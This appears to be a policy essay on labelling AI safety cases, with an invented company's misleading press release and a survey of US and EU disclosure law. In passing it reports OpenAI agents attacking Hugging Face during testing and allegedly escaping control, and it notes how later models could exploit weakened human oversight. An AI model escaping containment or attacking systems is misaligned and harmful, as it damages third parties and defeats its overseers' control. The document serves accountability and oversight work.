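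The Military Aviation Authority's 2019 article *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* distinguishes early safety cases from later ones. At the concept stage, the argument has to show that an aircraft is "capable of being safe". Later, it supports the judgement that the aircraft is "actually safe". A sketch of an AI safety case can help show that a system is capable of being safe, but showing that it is actually safe requires evidence about a real model.

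AI developers could name their documents after decisions in the same way, with pre-training, pre-internal-use and pre-release safety cases. ONR expects each case to take account of both earlier and later stages. Applying that expectation to AI would help to answer the objection by Feakins and colleagues to a separate safety case for pre-training.

Unlike a reactor under construction, which contains no nuclear fuel, an AI model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during testing. A developer would therefore need evidence that it could contain a dangerous model before training or testing it, not just a statement of intent.

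### Labels for AI documents

The Military Aviation Authority complains that people have used the term "safety case" inconsistently and "with a variety of prefixes", which can confuse those who manage safety. AI developers should therefore use a few labels with fixed meanings. Seven rules would cover most of what a reader needs:

1. State the status in the title and the abstract, for example "A safety case sketch for a hypothetical AI assistant". If there is a diagram, put the status in its top box as well, because people copy diagrams without the surrounding text. "To be shown: the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk" is still a definite claim that a reviewer can test.
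2. Name the model version, its safeguards, its users and what they will use it for. If the system is imaginary, say so here.
3. Mark every item of evidence as collected, hypothetical or missing.
4. List the open doubts, and say who has accepted any that will remain open.
5. Name the owner and the decision that the document supports. If it supports no decision, say that.
6. Say when the argument expires and which changes would end it sooner.
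7. Say who reviewed the document, what they could see and whether they could have stopped the decision.

Marking each piece of evidence as collected, missing or hypothetical would make the biggest difference to existing sketches. In the cyber template, the published research on attackers would count as collected and the test scores as missing. The contest in Anthropic's interpretability sketch would count as hypothetical. Each collected item should also carry a date and the name of the system it came from. Otherwise a developer could reuse test results from an old model in a safety case for a new one, and a reader would see only the word "collected".

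A summary could report that, of 20 items of evidence, six were collected, two were hypothetical and 12 were missing. Such a summary would be hard to mistake for a finished case. But the count doesn't measure each item's importance, and a case with 19 of the 20 items collected could still fail if the missing one was the test of whether its safeguards work.

Naming an owner achieves little if that person has only signed the document. ONR expects the organisation that owns a safety case to understand its assumptions and to be able to act on work others have done for it. Since June 2026, it has also expected organisations to disclose where AI was used to write or analyse their safety cases. It would be sensible for AI developers to do the same, because their own models may draft much of the argument.

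ONR normally expects nuclear operators to carry out a full review at least every ten years. That interval is far too long for AI, so expiry should depend mainly on events, such as further training or access to new tools. A case can also expire when the people around the model change. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how a company's defences could weaken because its staff gradually come to rely too much on AI, leaving gaps that a later model could exploit. A developer that halves the number of people who check a model's work should therefore review the safety case, even if the model is the same.

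Labels can also tempt people to grade a document on its presentation. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, proposes a score out of 100 for how well a public document supports a safety claim. Evidence about the model's capabilities is worth 14 points, so a document without any could in principle score 86. To prevent misreading, Samadi requires a separate label for confidence in the evidence, which is "low" if a claim depends mainly on evidence that is redacted, unspecified or still in the future. A well-written template should therefore be labelled "low" even if it scores well.

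### Five questions for a reader

Readers often meet a safety case only through somebody else's description of it. They can check the description with five questions:

1. What kind of document does the statement cite?
2. Does the document concern the same model, with the same safeguards and the same use?
3. Which results exist for that model, and who has checked them?
4. Who relied on the document, for which decision, and could they have decided against it?
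5. Which doubts remain, and when does the conclusion expire?

Suppose an invented company called Tarn issues this press statement, with a link to the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues:

> Tarn 2 is now available to all our business customers. A safety case developed with government researchers has shown that models like Tarn 2 pose no unacceptable cyber risk.

The answer to the first question is in the linked paper's title, which describes the paper as a template. The answer to the second is no, because the template is about a hypothetical system and Tarn 2 is real. The phrase "models like Tarn 2" obscures this difference. The researchers' connection with the government makes the claim sound more official, but they never examined Tarn 2.

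The statement has already failed as evidence of safety, but Tarn may have done relevant work. Suppose a journalist asks Tarn the other three questions. Tarn replies that its model found the weakness in 9 of 40 practice systems, while people with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity found it in 17. It has not tested whether the model can exploit such weaknesses, and nobody outside the company has checked the results. The head of product, who could have refused the release, approved it after reading a summary of the tests. The company has not yet decided when to repeat the tests.

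An accurate statement would read:

> Tarn 2 is now available to all our business customers. We have not completed a safety case for it. We tested part of its hacking ability with a method from a published template, which contains no results for any model. Tarn 2 found the weakness in 9 of 40 practice systems, and people with one to three years' experience found it in 17. We have not tested whether Tarn 2 can exploit such weaknesses, and nobody outside the company has checked our results. Our head of product approved the release. We will repeat the tests before we give the model new tools, and by 1 March at the latest.

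To write the last sentence, Tarn has to choose an expiry date it did not have before. The new statement is longer and much less reassuring. Unlike the original, it gives customers good reason to ask why Tarn released the model before it finished testing.

### Would the original statement be illegal?

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of the 2025 act SB 53, prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

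The definitions limit what this covers. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large one also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

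- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose Tarn is a large frontier developer. Its original statement is misleading, and probably material, but it may not be about catastrophic risk as the law defines it. In the cyber template's worked example, a person uses an AI model to attack critical infrastructure. If that person directs the attack, Tarn could argue that the model has human supervision, so the risk falls outside the definition however much damage the attack does. A court might disagree, for instance because a novice who barely understands an attack cannot meaningfully supervise it. The same statement about a safety case template for biological weapons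 risk would be much easier to prosecute, because the definition covers expert-level help with such weapons whether or not a person is in charge.

Tarn could also break the law through its safety framework. If Tarn promised in the framework to complete a safety case before each release, its press statement misleads people about whether it kept that promise, and breaking the promise is itself a violation. SB 53 makes some of a company's voluntary promises enforceable once they are in its framework. But a cautious company might therefore leave safety cases out of its framework.

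The exemption for reasonable statements gives clear labels some legal value. If a document's title and abstract state that it is a sketch with no test results, a developer would struggle to argue that citing it as proof was reasonable. That argument would be easier to make if the title were vague.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California (2025) caps them at $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million a year. They apply only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can sue for them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and added the exemption for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

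A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives AI companies a reason to avoid the subject. They could avoid it in interviews and blog posts, but a large developer releasing a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may redact some details, but it generally has to explain why. The law does not require it to say whether a safety case it mentions is finished.

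New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same ban and exemption. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the act gives members of the public no right to sue. According to the National Law Review, an earlier version covered only knowingly false or misleading statements in documents produced under the act. The amended version can also cover careless statements and statements made elsewhere, such as in a press release.

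Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must write a safety and security framework before they release a model, and must assess, reduce and report risks throughout the model's life, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* says they also commit to describing in a Model Report how they intend the model to behave. A careless reader could mistake that description for evidence of how the model actually behaves. If Tarn passed off a template as a finished safety case in its Model Report, it would fail to report its risks accurately. The Code is less likely to cover the same claim in a press statement, though European laws on misleading advertising might.

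General laws may matter as much as those written for AI. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. According to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

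These are allegations, and they concern OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards, not a safety case. But Tarn's press statement is also an assurance to customers, and an unfair competition claim would not depend on SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk.

The bans in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers. A minister who cites a sketch as proof that a model is safe would not break either law, nor would a newspaper that repeats the mistake.

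### What labels cannot fix

Someone can still misquote a correctly labelled document. A ministerial adviser might copy the claim from the top of a diagram and leave out the words "to be shown". The writers can make this less likely by providing one accurate sentence to quote, and they can ask for a correction if it still happens.

A label can also be wrong. If people expect less of a sketch than of a decision safety case, a company has a reason to call a document exploratory even though its managers relied on it when deciding to release a model. Outsiders could not detect this from the text and would need records of the decision or the testimony of someone who was there.

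A safety case can also have accurate labels and no missing evidence, and still reach the wrong conclusion. Google DeepMind's case claimed that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Outside reviewers gave the CrowdStrike outage as one counterexample and an accident at the trading firm Knight Capital as a second. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million without anyone having to hide anything. The loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so the example is weaker than the CrowdStrike outage, but it shows how much damage a single change can do when ordinary checks fail. Better labels would not have exposed the problem with Google DeepMind's claim, which the reviewers found by looking for counterexamples.
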